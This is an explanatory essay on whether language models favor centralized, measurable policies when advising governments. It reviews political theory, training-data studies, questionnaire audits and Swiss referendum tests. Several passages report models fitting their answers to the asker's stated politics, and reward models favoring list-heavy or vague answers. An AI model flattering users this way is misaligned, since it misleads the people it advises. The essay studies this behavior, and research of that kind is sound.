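# Do language models favor centralized, measurable policies when they give governance advice?

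## The claim and its parts

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and answer users' questions. People in and around government ask them about housing, climate, welfare and economic policy. Some observers suspect that their advice favors policies that a central authority can order and measure over policies that change as results come in or that rely on local knowledge, the practical knowledge of particular places and people that is seldom written down. Because a handful of models answer the same questions for many officials, even a small bias would recur in places that have nothing else in common.

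If a mayor asks a model how to reduce homelessness, the model might recommend a national target of halving the number of people sleeping outdoors in five years, with every city counting them on the same night and the counts published on a dashboard. Or it might recommend that the city give money to shelters, churches and tenants' groups in each neighborhood, let them decide whom to house and how, and meet every six months to drop whatever is failing. A score that counted the first answer as favoring centralization and the second as opposing it would be hard to interpret, because the two plans differ in four ways at once.

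### Four questions

The plans differ in who acts, whether the state, firms in a market, or a community of people who deal with each other directly. They also differ in the level at which somebody decides. In a centralized policy, a higher authority makes the decision and imposes it on many places at once. The plans also differ in how measurable the aim is and whether anyone can revise the measure later. The designers of an adaptive policy expect to revise it, rather than just allowing for revision, and decide beforehand what would make them do so.

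A preference for government action is different from a preference for centralization. A city that taxes empty homes to pay for shelters is using the state's power to compel and penalize, but the tax is local. A model that recommends this tax has favored government without favoring centralization. A market solution can also be centralized, as when a hotel chain rents emergency rooms to two hundred cities under one set of rules from a single head office.

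A centralized policy can also be open to revision. A ministry can pay fifty towns to try different approaches, compare the results after two years and extend only what worked. The ministry provides the money and the rules of comparison, the towns choose the methods, and the program is designed to change. Central banks set one interest rate for a whole country, largely from published statistics, and reconsider it every few weeks, so the policy is about as centralized and measurable as any and also among the most often revised. Local groups can have measurable aims too. If a neighborhood group promises to get the eleven people in its park indoors by December, its target is as measurable as any ministry's.

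These parts of the claim are separate from the left-right divide. The question of who acts comes closest to it, because left-wing parties generally ask more of the state and right-wing parties more of markets, but community provision has supporters on both sides, from cooperatives to church charities. National governments of both left and right override cities that disagree with them. Both sides like numerical targets when the numbers suit them, and either can use a law that expires unless legislators renew it. So evidence that a model sounds like a left-leaning or right-leaning voter does not show whether it favors centralized, measurable policies.

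Here, a model has a lean if its advice consistently differs in one direction from a stated benchmark, such as expert judgment or published findings. A preference alone doesn't show a lean, because a model that recommended centralized, measurable policies every time might be right.

### Legibility and how it fails

Much of the vocabulary for this worry comes from political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott's term "legibility" means, roughly, how easily an authority can record, count and compare something from a distance. Early states knew very little about their subjects, and Scott interprets permanent surnames, land registers and standard weights as attempts to fix that. In each case, officials imposed a uniform system on varied local practices so that they could track them from the capital.

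His model case is the scientific forestry that officials in Prussia and Saxony developed between about 1765 and 1800. The crown wanted revenue, and its officials judged a forest mainly by how much timber they could take from it each year. That number left out the leaves villagers fed to cattle, the twigs they used for fencing, the bark and roots they used for medicine, and nearly all the plants and animals. Scott describes the method in more detail in *The Trouble with the View from Above*, a 2010 Cato Unbound exchange with several commentators. Foresters marked off sample plots, sorted the trees into five size classes, estimated the timber in each class from the geometry of cones, and counted the trees in each. They could then use assumptions about growth to calculate the largest cut the forest would sustain.

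After describing the forest, the foresters rebuilt it to fit the description. They planted Norway spruce or Scotch pine, all of one age, in straight rows, and cleared the underbrush so that crews could work by a few simple rules. For nearly a century this gave steady yields at low cost, and German forestry became the world standard. Then growth fell steeply, because the first plantings had lived off soil that the old forest had built up, and the cleared, uniform forest did not replace it. Disease and storms also did more damage where the trees were all alike. Managers eventually paid for fertilizer and pesticides and tried to bring back the birds, insects and mammals that had disappeared.

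The delay makes policy advice hard to judge. An inspector who checked the yields after fifty years would have called the scheme a success, because the problems were developing in things that nobody was measuring.

Counting can also change what people do. France taxed doors and windows from the 1790s until 1917, because assessors could quickly estimate the size of a house by counting them. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and according to Scott, this harmed rural health for more than a century. Economists and policy analysts call this a second-order effect, a consequence of how people and institutions respond to a policy.

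Scott argues that the great disasters of state planning, such as Soviet collectivization and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers into villages, required four conditions together: an administrative ordering of nature and society; high modernism, his term for an uncritical faith that experts can design social life along scientific lines; an authoritarian state willing to force the design through; and a civil society too weak to resist. He does not conclude that legibility is bad. Administrative ordering by itself is an everyday tool of government, and welfare systems depend on it as much as tyrants do. Scott allows that even high modernism could spur reform in parliamentary countries where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens.

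A language model could plausibly add to administrative ordering and to overconfidence in design, but it has much less effect on whether the mayor faces an elected council and a free press. In a working democracy, then, a tendency to recommend dashboards would more likely cause losses like those in the forestry case, where officials neglect what they do not count, than anything resembling collectivization.

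### Dispersed knowledge and local rules

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an older work of economics, Hayek (1945) reached a conclusion close to Scott's. He argued that whether one authority or many separate people should plan an economy depends on where the relevant knowledge is. He granted that a well-chosen body of experts may be in the best position when that knowledge is scientific. But much useful knowledge is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place," such as knowing that a machine is idle, a ship is sailing half empty, or a worker's skill is being wasted. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central planner, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on exactly those differences. The planner therefore has to find some way of leaving the decision to the "man on the spot."

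But that person knows little about what is happening elsewhere. Hayek's answer is the price system. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and its users use less of it without needing to know why. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, the economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999) wrote that Scott's central argument was very close to Hayek's, and he found it odd how little Scott acknowledged the debt.

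Scott and Hayek disagree about markets. Scott holds that large-scale capitalism flattens local variety just as much as the state does, since markets reduce quality to a price and reward standard goods. Timothy B. Lee, a technology-policy scholar, replied in the Cato Unbound exchange that any cooperation between people discards some information, and that competition at least lets people replace a bad standard with a better one. That is a fair defense of markets in tomatoes, the example they were discussing, but it helps the mayor less. Hardly anybody bids for a shelter bed, so an outreach worker who knows that a certain man will never sleep in a dormitory can't convey that through a price. Hayek's reason for leaving the decision to her still holds, but something other than prices has to coordinate her decision with everyone else's.

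Sometimes the people who share a resource govern it themselves. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied common-pool resources, such as pastures and irrigation systems, which many people draw on and can exhaust. Many theorists expected the users to ruin such a resource unless somebody divided it into private property or an outside authority took charge. Ostrom described mountain commons in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines where the users had made and enforced their own rules. These arrangements ranged in age from more than 100 years to more than 1,000.

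One of them is in Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people. Regulations of 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half of each fine. Cheating was hard to hide because the villagers already had to count each family's cows to work out its share of the cheese. All citizens voted on the village statutes. The anthropologist Robert Netting, whose fieldwork Ostrom drew on, reported in the 1970s that the villagers still enforced the rule. A communal rule made locally can therefore be both measurable and inflexible, since this one rested entirely on a head count and stood for over 450 years.

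Ostrom doubted that these communities had found optimal solutions, and she also examined groups that failed, some of which ended in violence or a ruined resource. Her cases show that self-government can work over very long periods, which refutes the view that it never does, but they don't show that a city's homeless services resemble an alpine pasture, where the users know one another and depend on the same grass. Törbel also excluded outsiders from its common pasture, even if they bought land there.

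### The case for legibility

People are often worse off when the state lacks information about them. Officials running a vaccination campaign need to know how many children live in a district and which of them have had a dose. Engineers who lay sewers need a map of the houses, and they can use figures on illness to decide where to dig first. Taxing similar households alike requires some record of what each one owns. Scott himself credits state simplification with making public-health measures and poor relief possible. He also notes that officials without good records tended either to demand too much tax, which led people to flee or revolt, or to collect less than was available.

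Scott's best example is a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, which tells each of them where it goes. But several other towns also have a Durham Road, so someone injured in a crash on this one needs the ambulance dispatcher to know it as Route 77.

DeLong's harder criticism in the Cato Unbound exchange was that people are not necessarily freer when the state cannot see how they live. In 542 the emperor Justinian, who could not see what went on in the countryside, complained that landowners were hiring away soldiers he had trained and paid. One of these landowners was Flavius Apion, who had held high office under Justinian. Apion's tenant Anoup, whose cattle had died, wrote to him begging for mercy and called himself a slave, though legally he was not. DeLong acknowledged that a state that sees more is also dangerous,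 since it may use what it knows against its own people. Scott largely accepted the criticism, writing that local practice can be oppressive and that legibility is a capacity whose value depends on what people use it for.

Adaptive policy also depends on measurement, so a model's recommendation to count something is not by itself a sign of bias. In the mayor's example, the neighborhood scheme needs a record of who found a home and who went back to the street, or the six-monthly meeting would have no evidence to work from. The worry applies better to advice that treats the count as the aim, or that recommends a central target where the knowledge needed to decide is local.

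### How a model comes to give advice

In *High Modernism made our world*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2024) argues that few people would want to live without the abstractions Scott criticized, and that Scott never offered a convincing alternative. Farrell leaves open where language models fit. They simplify the text they learn from, but they are neither explicit rules like those planners wrote nor practical know-how.

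Training usually has two broad stages. In pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model, including web pages, books and computer code, and have it predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The model gives every possible token a probability, and an algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. After trillions of such predictions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including arguments for contradictory policies. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers by training it on examples of good answers, and by having people or other models score its attempts and reinforcing the ones that score well. The reply to the mayor therefore depends both on what people have written about homelessness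 and on what the scorers rewarded, and either could bias it.

Models also show sycophancy, a tendency to fit their answers to the user's views or identity. Suppose a model recommends the neighborhood scheme to the mayor after she mentions that she distrusts the national government, but recommends the dashboard to a ministry official who asks the same question. Either answer alone would look like evidence of the model's own preference, though the model may only have been adapting to the person who asked. Distinguishing preference from sycophancy requires asking the question again with the asker's opinions changed or left out.

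## Reasons to expect a lean, and reasons not to

Nobody has traced a preference for centralized, measurable policies to a specific part of a model's training. Four mechanisms could produce one. Two lie in the text that models learn from, one in how officials ask their questions, and one in post-training. Three other mechanisms could cancel the preference or push models the other way. Researchers have measured parts of several of these mechanisms, usually while studying something else, but only argument supports the rest.

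### What people write down, and who writes it

Much of what an outreach worker knows is never written down. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on checking software in the age of AI, makes the general point that information an AI tool can't access can't affect its results. That is nearly a tautology, and it doesn't establish how much information is missing. People do record some practical knowledge in memoirs, online forums and meeting minutes.

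If the missing knowledge matters, a model's advice should be least detailed on how a service runs from day to day, and worst where people pass on their practice by word of mouth. But the advice needn't favor centralized policies. A model that doesn't know how one neighborhood's shelters fill up could recommend a national target, or it could equally recommend asking the people who run them. For the missing knowledge to produce a centralizing lean, the model must also fill the gap with whatever the written record contains.

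A second mechanism would supply that step. Ministries and international agencies publish strategies, guidance and evaluations in bulk, and tenants' groups mostly don't. The nearest measurements concern state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese-language part of an open training corpus for documents that shared long runs of words with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found over 3.1 million matches, which was 1.64% of the documents searched and about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches were on known government or news sites, so most of this text came from other sites. State media's share is far higher in some other languages, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts it at up to 17.8% of web data for Uyghur.

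Waight and colleagues then continued pretraining an open model, Llama 2 13B, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

This is experimental evidence that an institution can change a model's answers by publishing a lot. Waight and colleagues argue that the same applies to any large institution, such as a company or a religious denomination, though they tested only states. Their experiment changed how favorably the model described a government. Training on many housing strategies might teach a model to recommend targets, or it might only teach the model a ministry's writing style. If central bodies' output does cause a lean, the lean should already exist after pretraining,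 be strongest on subjects where those bodies write most of the text, and vary with the language of the question.

Models may also copy recorded human behavior, whether or not it is presented as good. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that two currencies had exactly equal value and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would prefer the larger amount, so this isn't evidence that people like Tenits more, yet the models still tended to favor Tenits. In another experiment, the models read abstracts of scientific papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The more loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models showed, even though the text described it as a bias. This second result is less surprising because the prompt had told the models to use only the information provided.

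By analogy, many studies criticizing central targets might still teach a model that setting targets is what governments do. This is a conjecture, because these experiments put the text in the prompt rather than in the training data, and the choices were between lotteries.

### The political content of training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the political leanings of training text with those of the models trained on it. They chose three open models whose training corpora don't overlap (OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B), all small by current standards. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset, excluding code and mathematics, and used two other language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

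Most of the text was neutral. Left- and right-leaning documents together made up about 5.4% of the pretraining data and 2.5% of the post-training data, which was available only for OLMo. The pretraining corpora had between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In post-training, the ratio was about 6.3 in the example answers and 4.5 in the data recording which answers people prefer.

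The next step was to score the data on eight policy issues. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the score is (S − O) / (S + O), which runs from −1 to 1. In Falcon2's corpus, 658 documents supported a larger welfare state and 310 opposed it, for a score of 0.36, while 397 supported free-market economic policy and 1,153 opposed it, for a score of −0.49.

Ceron and colleagues scored the models on the same scale using 239 statements from voting-advice applications in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. They gave the models 72 versions of each statement and sampled 30 answers to each, because small changes in wording can reverse a model's answer.

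The data's scores and the models' scores matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was between 0.91 and 0.96 for OLMo across its training stages and 0.88 for Falcon2. For Pythia it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant because the model gave so many invalid answers. OLMo's stances were in the same direction before post-training, but weaker.

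These correlations can't establish that a model got its views from its particular pretraining data. Each is based on only eight points, one per issue. The four pretraining corpora are also so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that Falcon2's stances would probably match OLMo's corpus nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative rather than causal.

A bigger gap for the mayor's question is that none of the eight issues is about which level of government should decide or how measurable a policy's aim should be. The closest is economic policy, where the documents and the models both tended to oppose free-market positions. That is some reason to expect models to prefer the state to the market, but no reason to expect them to prefer national government to local.

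### Questions that name no place

The third mechanism is a lack of local detail. If a mayor asks "How do we reduce homelessness?" without describing her city, the model can only answer in general terms, which suit measures that work the same way everywhere.

Language models assume American rules only some of the time. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models on 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage," that didn't name a country. Each prompt was run in English and in Chinese, and an annotator read all 2,520 answers to see which country's rules each one used. With no further instructions, the four American models answered the English prompts in general terms 35% of the time, compared several countries 35% of the time, and used American rules 29% of the time. When told to give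 a single answer, the models rarely compared countries, and 74.5% of the English answers from American and Chinese models combined used American rules.

If a question doesn't name a place, a model may assume one. Wang and Suresh suggest that it picks the country that dominates text in the question's language, but their study couldn't test this. An earlier paper, *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), found, mainly from another model's ratings, that GPT-4o's default answers best suited Western and high-income users. For a mayor in Kenya who asks in English, the more likely problem may be advice that fits an American city, whether or not it favors centralized policies.

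This mechanism is easy to test, because any lean it causes should shrink as the question includes more detail. If a model still recommends the national dashboard after reading a page about the city's shelters, budget and landlords, something else is causing the lean.

### Models as social technologies

In 2024, Farrell left open where language models fit in Scott's scheme. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) gave a more definite answer in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argue that large models belong with markets, bureaucracies and print, and that it is a mistake to think of them as intelligent agents in the making.

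Their argument begins with the simplified summaries that large societies depend on, such as prices, election results and GDP figures. A language model likewise compresses an enormous body of writing into a form that others can use and rearrange. All such summaries have blind spots. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. A language model's blind spot should be rare or new situations, because developers build models to reproduce patterns of text well on average, which makes them most accurate on common situations.

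Farrell and colleagues think this might make societies more uniform. They also think societies could become less uniform if people set up models with different perspectives to debate one another. They report no measurements, and they wrote in early 2025 about models much weaker than today's.

Even if they are right, a model can give uniform advice without favoring centralization. If the most common recommendation in its training text is to let neighborhoods decide, the model will recommend that to all two hundred cities. To test their claim, researchers could check whether a model's recommendations for very different places vary less than those of people who know the places.

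An earlier essay, *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023), points in another direction. It uses "high-tech modernism" to mean the use of machine learning to organize social, economic and political life. In its account, algorithms sort people into categories, as a bureaucracy does, and adjust to what people do, as a market does. The categories can be much finer than those officials use. Netflix, for example, sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities" and moves them between these based on what they choose. Machine learning also picks up some of the tacit information that older bureaucracies threw away.

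On this view, people lose the ability to see how somebody has classified them and to object. American lenders once refused loans to whole neighborhoods, and anyone could see it on a map. A lender's algorithm may now use signals as faint as the average battery level of an applicant's phone.

Most of Farrell and Fourcade's examples are platforms and scoring systems, and they mention language models only in passing. The part of their account about self-adjustment doesn't apply well to policy advice. Netflix gets data each time a viewer abandons a film, but a model that recommends a shelter plan seldom receives data on who found a home. The part about visibility applies better, because residents can challenge the categories in a ministry's published plan more easily than a model's omission of an option from a private answer to the mayor. If their account applies, the advice may seem closely tailored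 while the choices behind it stay hidden, so crude, uniform plans are the wrong thing to look for.

### What raters reward

The fourth mechanism occurs during post-training. People who compare answers quickly may reward lists that look complete and include measurable targets, and the model would then learn to produce them.

There is good evidence about the lists. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset of people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers use this dataset to train reward models, which are programs that score new answers. When only one answer used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for technical jargon. The researchers also rewrote answers to change only one feature, and found that reward models and language models used as judges preferred the structured version in 89.5%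 of cases. The reward models disagreed with human judges relatively rarely on this feature, so people seem to like lists too.

The evidence about targets is weaker and mixed. *OffsetBias* (2024) and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describe a "concreteness" bias in models that grade answers, a preference for specific details such as numerical values. This bias would favor a promise to halve the number of people sleeping outdoors in five years. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models also favored vague answers, which make many broad claims, over specific ones. When comparing a vague answer with a specific one, the models disagreed with most human judges more than half the time. A ten-point plan with no figures might therefore score as well as the five-year target.

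None of these studies used policy advice, and a neighborhood scheme can have bullet points and numbers as easily as a national one. If raters are responsible, the lean should grow between pretraining and post-training. It should also fade when a test presents the local and central plans in the same format, with equally precise figures.

### Why there might be no lean

Current policy writing often praises communities, participation and local control, and models learn from that too. In their topic analysis, Ceron and colleagues found a cluster of documents whose typical words included "equity," "housing," "community" and "affordable." It was among the 20 most frequent topics in the left-leaning part of OLMo's pretraining data but not in the right-leaning part. We can't tell from these words alone whether the documents support letting communities make decisions.

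If models have absorbed this writing, they should often recommend community involvement, perhaps only because the words sound pleasant. Researchers have offered the same explanation for models' business advice. The effect should be stronger when a model writes freely than when it has to divide a budget. A ministry can call its own program community-based, so a test has to look at who would have the final say.

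Caution could hide a lean or replace it. Developers train models to be careful on contested questions, and a careful answer to the mayor might list the arguments for both plans or recommend a national framework with local flexibility. Wang and Suresh's results fit this pattern. The American models settled on one country's rules in 37% of their answers when they had no added instructions, and in 76% when they had to give a single answer. The study couldn't determine whether training for caution caused the difference, and choosing a country is not the same as choosing a policy. If the pattern extends to policy, models should show little lean when they answer freely and more when they must pick one of the options given. Forcing a choice would then reveal a preference that few officials encounter. The compromise answer isn't neutral, however, because it still recommends a national framework.

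The last reason for doubt is that an official can give a model local documents. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) points out that models can search more text than a team could read, including citizens' views and existing policies. A model can get through ten years of minutes from two hundred town councils, which no ministry has the staff to read. Its advice should become more local as it reads more of these documents.

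Documents have limits. *Metis AI* (2026), which applies Scott's ideas about practical knowledge to AI, borrows a distinction between uncertainty, where information is missing, and equivocality, where people interpret the same information in conflicting ways. More data helps only with uncertainty. If shelter staff and their neighbors draw opposite conclusions from the same log of complaints, a longer log won't resolve their disagreement.

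Local documents may also strengthen the case for central control. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) offer a theoretical model in which powerful AI weakens Hayek's case for local decisions by making tacit local knowledge transferable and by letting headquarters process far more information. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, and find the early evidence largely consistent with this. They also describe conditions that still favor decentralization.

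Their subject is mainly firms, but a ministry could reason the same way. Once its model has read the outreach worker's notes, the ministry has less reason to leave the decision to her. A test that adds local documents therefore has to record separately whether the advice uses the local facts and who would get to decide under that advice.

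## Political questionnaires and referendum votes

Most of what researchers know about the politics of language models comes from questionnaires written for people. A researcher gives the model a list of statements, has it pick one of a few fixed answers to each, and converts the answers into a position on a scale. The method takes little enough work that researchers can compare dozens of models, and it usually places them left of center. Whether this result is relevant to centralized, measurable policies depends on how reliable it is and which topics the statements cover.

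### How a questionnaire produces a score

Researchers have most often used the Political Compass, an online test from 2001. It has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." It gives two scores between −10 and 10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. The scoring is proprietary, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitting a linear model to the scores it returned. They found that 18 propositions count only toward the economic score, 43 count only toward the social one, and one, about monopolies, counts toward neither.

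This scoring can assign a political position to a model that has none. A program that ignored the propositions and always chose the first option, "strongly disagree," would score 0 on the economic axis and 4.36 on the social axis, well into the authoritarian range. One that answered at random would score in the center on average. To cancel out the effects of answer order and labeling, Debevc and colleagues reversed both. The smallest of their eight models, Gemma 3 1B, then scored near the center, but only because its answers were split evenly between pointing in the left-libertarian direction and pointing away from it, as chance would predict. Its score therefore reflected a lack of detectable politics rather than moderate views. In the largest Gemma model, about 70% of answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction on both axes.

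They also varied the language, instructions and answer format across 300 combinations. Changing the language alone often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but the larger models still came out left-libertarian on average, so the direction is more trustworthy than any exact coordinate. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, give another reason to trust the direction. By their count, agreement is the right-wing answer to 36 of the propositions and the left-wing answer to only 20, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads should score further right.

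Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, traces this finding to 2022 work on GPT-2 by Ruibo Liu and colleagues. Other researchers have since repeated it with dozens of models and in many countries. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, also found that ChatGPT's values differ from those of the average American. Post-training probably accounts for much of this. According to the studies that Barmettler reviews, models start near the center and move left when developers train them to follow instructions. Consistent with this, Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo leaned the same way before post-training, but less strongly.

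A common objection is that hardly anybody uses a model this way. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, argues that political tests have calibration biases and that picking from a fixed list doesn't resemble ordinary use, so he also coded the policy recommendations that models write. Debevc and colleagues found some evidence that the format matters. Qwen models scored almost two points further left on the economic axis when they reasoned in writing before answering than when they answered directly, though only 12 prompt configurations per model allowed an exact comparison.

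### The same models on real ballots

Barmettler asked whether a model that sounds left-wing on a questionnaire also sides with the left on an actual ballot proposal. Switzerland suits this question because its citizens vote on national proposals up to four times a year, each with an official booklet, and its parties publish a recommendation on each proposal. Its six main parties also range fairly clearly from left to right: the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Green Liberals, Die Mitte ("The Centre"), the Liberals (FDP) and the Swiss People's Party.

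The questionnaire was Smartvote, which Swiss voters and candidates fill in to see how well they match. It has 75 questions, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler left out eight that ask people to divide a budget. Answers of yes, rather yes, rather no and no count as 100, 75, 25 and 0. To measure agreement between a model and a party, he averaged the squared differences between their answers. If D is that average, agreement is 100 × (1 − D/100²), so identical answers score 100.

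He put these questions to 72 models and dropped six, mostly because they refused too often. He compared the rest with the 184 members of the National Council who belonged to a main party and had answered Smartvote. All 66 models fell into one narrow region to the left of the parliament's average. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the Swiss People's Party. For 37 of the models, however, agreement did not fall steadily from left to right, most often because they agreed best with the Green Liberals.

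Barmettler had nine flagship models answer yes or no to the proposals in 48 national votes held between March 2021 and March 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.20, Mistral Large, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Command A. Each model saw each proposal in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and at three levels of detail: the booklet's short summary, the summary with factual background, and the full text with the arguments of both sides. Some booklets lacked a chapter, which left 5,094 answers. The main analysis uses the short German summaries. Gemini refused to answer 98% of those, so the results come from the other eight models.

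On Smartvote, the correlation between how far right a party is and how much a model agrees with it averaged −0.77 for these eight models, where −1 would mean that agreement falls with every step to the right. On the ballots, it averaged +0.34, and the models tended to agree most with the parties in the middle. Five of the eight agreed most with Die Mitte. On average, the models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the ballots. From Smartvote to the ballots, agreement fell by 37 points for the Social Democrats but by only 6 for the Liberals.

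The correlation moved in the same direction for all eight models, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The pattern on the ballots is less certain than this shift, because each correlation is based on six parties and none of the eight ballot correlations was statistically significant. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict how far left it voted, but eight models are too few to conclude much from this.

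Barmettler favors the explanation that Smartvote asks about principles, while a ballot proposal is a specific bill with costs, so a model may approve of progressive principles and still reject the bills that would carry them out. This distinction is only rough. Smartvote's question about a minimum wage of 4,000 francs is as specific as many bills, and its prompts included arguments on both sides, whereas the short ballot summaries included none. The tests also cover different policies, and Smartvote compares models with individual politicians' answers, while the ballot test uses official party recommendations. Yes-or-no answers generally lower agreement. Barmettler argues that they can't reverse the direction of a trend, but he grants that he can't fully separate the effect of the format from a real change in behavior.

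Another possible explanation is that models remember the referendum results from their training data. GPT-5.4, which may have read them, voted with the Swiss majority on 97.9% of the proposals. Barmettler replies that remembering the results would not determine which party a model agrees with. That seems doubtful, because centrist parties are usually on the winning side of Swiss referendums, so a model that recalled the results would look centrist. His stronger evidence against this explanation is that models did not do significantly worse on votes held after their release, though the samples are small, with only eight such votes each for Llama and Command A.

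### Voting no to everything

Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals (94%) and Mistral on 40 (83%). The political direction of a proposal made little difference. Barmettler classed a yes vote as progressive on 23 proposals and conservative on 17. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, and Mistral rejected 78% and 88%.

This looks like a preference for the status quo, which other researchers have also found in experiments on climate dilemmas. It could also explain part of the shift toward the center. Left-wing parties recommend yes more often, so a model that votes no on most proposals will disagree with them more, even if it isn't right-wing. But the other six models voted yes about half the time, so a general aversion to change is a weaker explanation for them.

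Even Mistral's caution depended on the language. It voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although the Romansh figure rests on only about 28 answers because the model refused so many of the questions. Llama went from 65% in German to 94% in Italian. GPT-5.4, by contrast, gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the proposals. Two towns in the same country could therefore get opposite advice from the same model about the same law, and it is not obvious in advance which models do this.

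A model that deferred to central government would tend to follow the recommendations of the Federal Council, Switzerland's national executive. The models' agreement with the council ranged from 48% to 89%. DeepSeek had one of the highest rates, but it agreed with the centrist party Die Mitte almost exactly as often. Barmettler concludes that such models are centrist rather than deferential, but rates this close support either reading equally well.

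### The politics of the person asking

All these tests use a prompt that doesn't describe the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that such a prompt isn't neutral, because a model may guess who is asking and fit its answers to that guess. In April 2026, they gave six models the Political Compass, the Pew Political Typology, and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys for which they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered. Then they repeated the compass, the typology, and the 500 most partisan survey questions, changing only what the asker claimed to be. The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

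When the prompt didn't describe the asker, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. On the 500 partisan questions, their answers were closer to Democrats' answers 70% to 77% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel then added one sentence before the question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of answers closer to Democrats' fell to between 14% and 43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. On the compass, five of the six models crossed into the right half. GPT-5, for example, moved from −1.07 to +0.47 on a scale from −2 to 2. GPT-4o also moved right but stayed in the left half.

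An asker who claimed to be a progressive Democrat had much less effect, raising the share to between 85% and 93%. The shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by how far the whole distribution of answers moved. Some of that difference arises because the models started near the left end and had little room to move further left.

Törnberg and Schimmel also attribute part of the usual left-of-center score to sycophancy toward an academic whom the model assumes to be left-wing. For each of the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no description of the asker, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time, not far below the 87% for a declared progressive. When asked who was probably asking, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses.

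The Republican sentence clearly had a large effect, but the reason is less certain. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could work as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel argue against that reading because the models furthest to the left at the start also moved furthest to the right, and they argue that models with firm political commitments would have resisted. But the same correlation would appear if the sentence simply worked as an instruction to answer like a conservative, because the models that started furthest left would have the furthest to go.

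One of their checks also suggests that the imagined academic accounts for little of the lean. When they described the asker as a student doing civics homework, an ordinary American answering a survey, or a retiree filling in a form, the answers moved less than a tenth as far as they did for the conservative Republican. So a person who mentions no party probably gets roughly the same left-leaning answers as a researcher does, and a person who mentions one may get different answers. The pattern may extend beyond the United States, since Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian research news service, reports on a 2026 paper that calls models "ideological chameleons" in Brazilian politics.

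In one test, a model's voting advice did not show the left-wing bias we would expect if models simply pressed their questionnaire answers on users. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes and spending, immigration and climate, along with how much each voter cared about each issue, and had it recommend a party. They compared its recommendations with those of a formula that measures the distance between the voter and each party on every issue, multiplies it by the issue's importance, and picks the party with the smallest total. The model and the formula agreed for just under 70% of voters. But the model recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended the far-left Die Linke.

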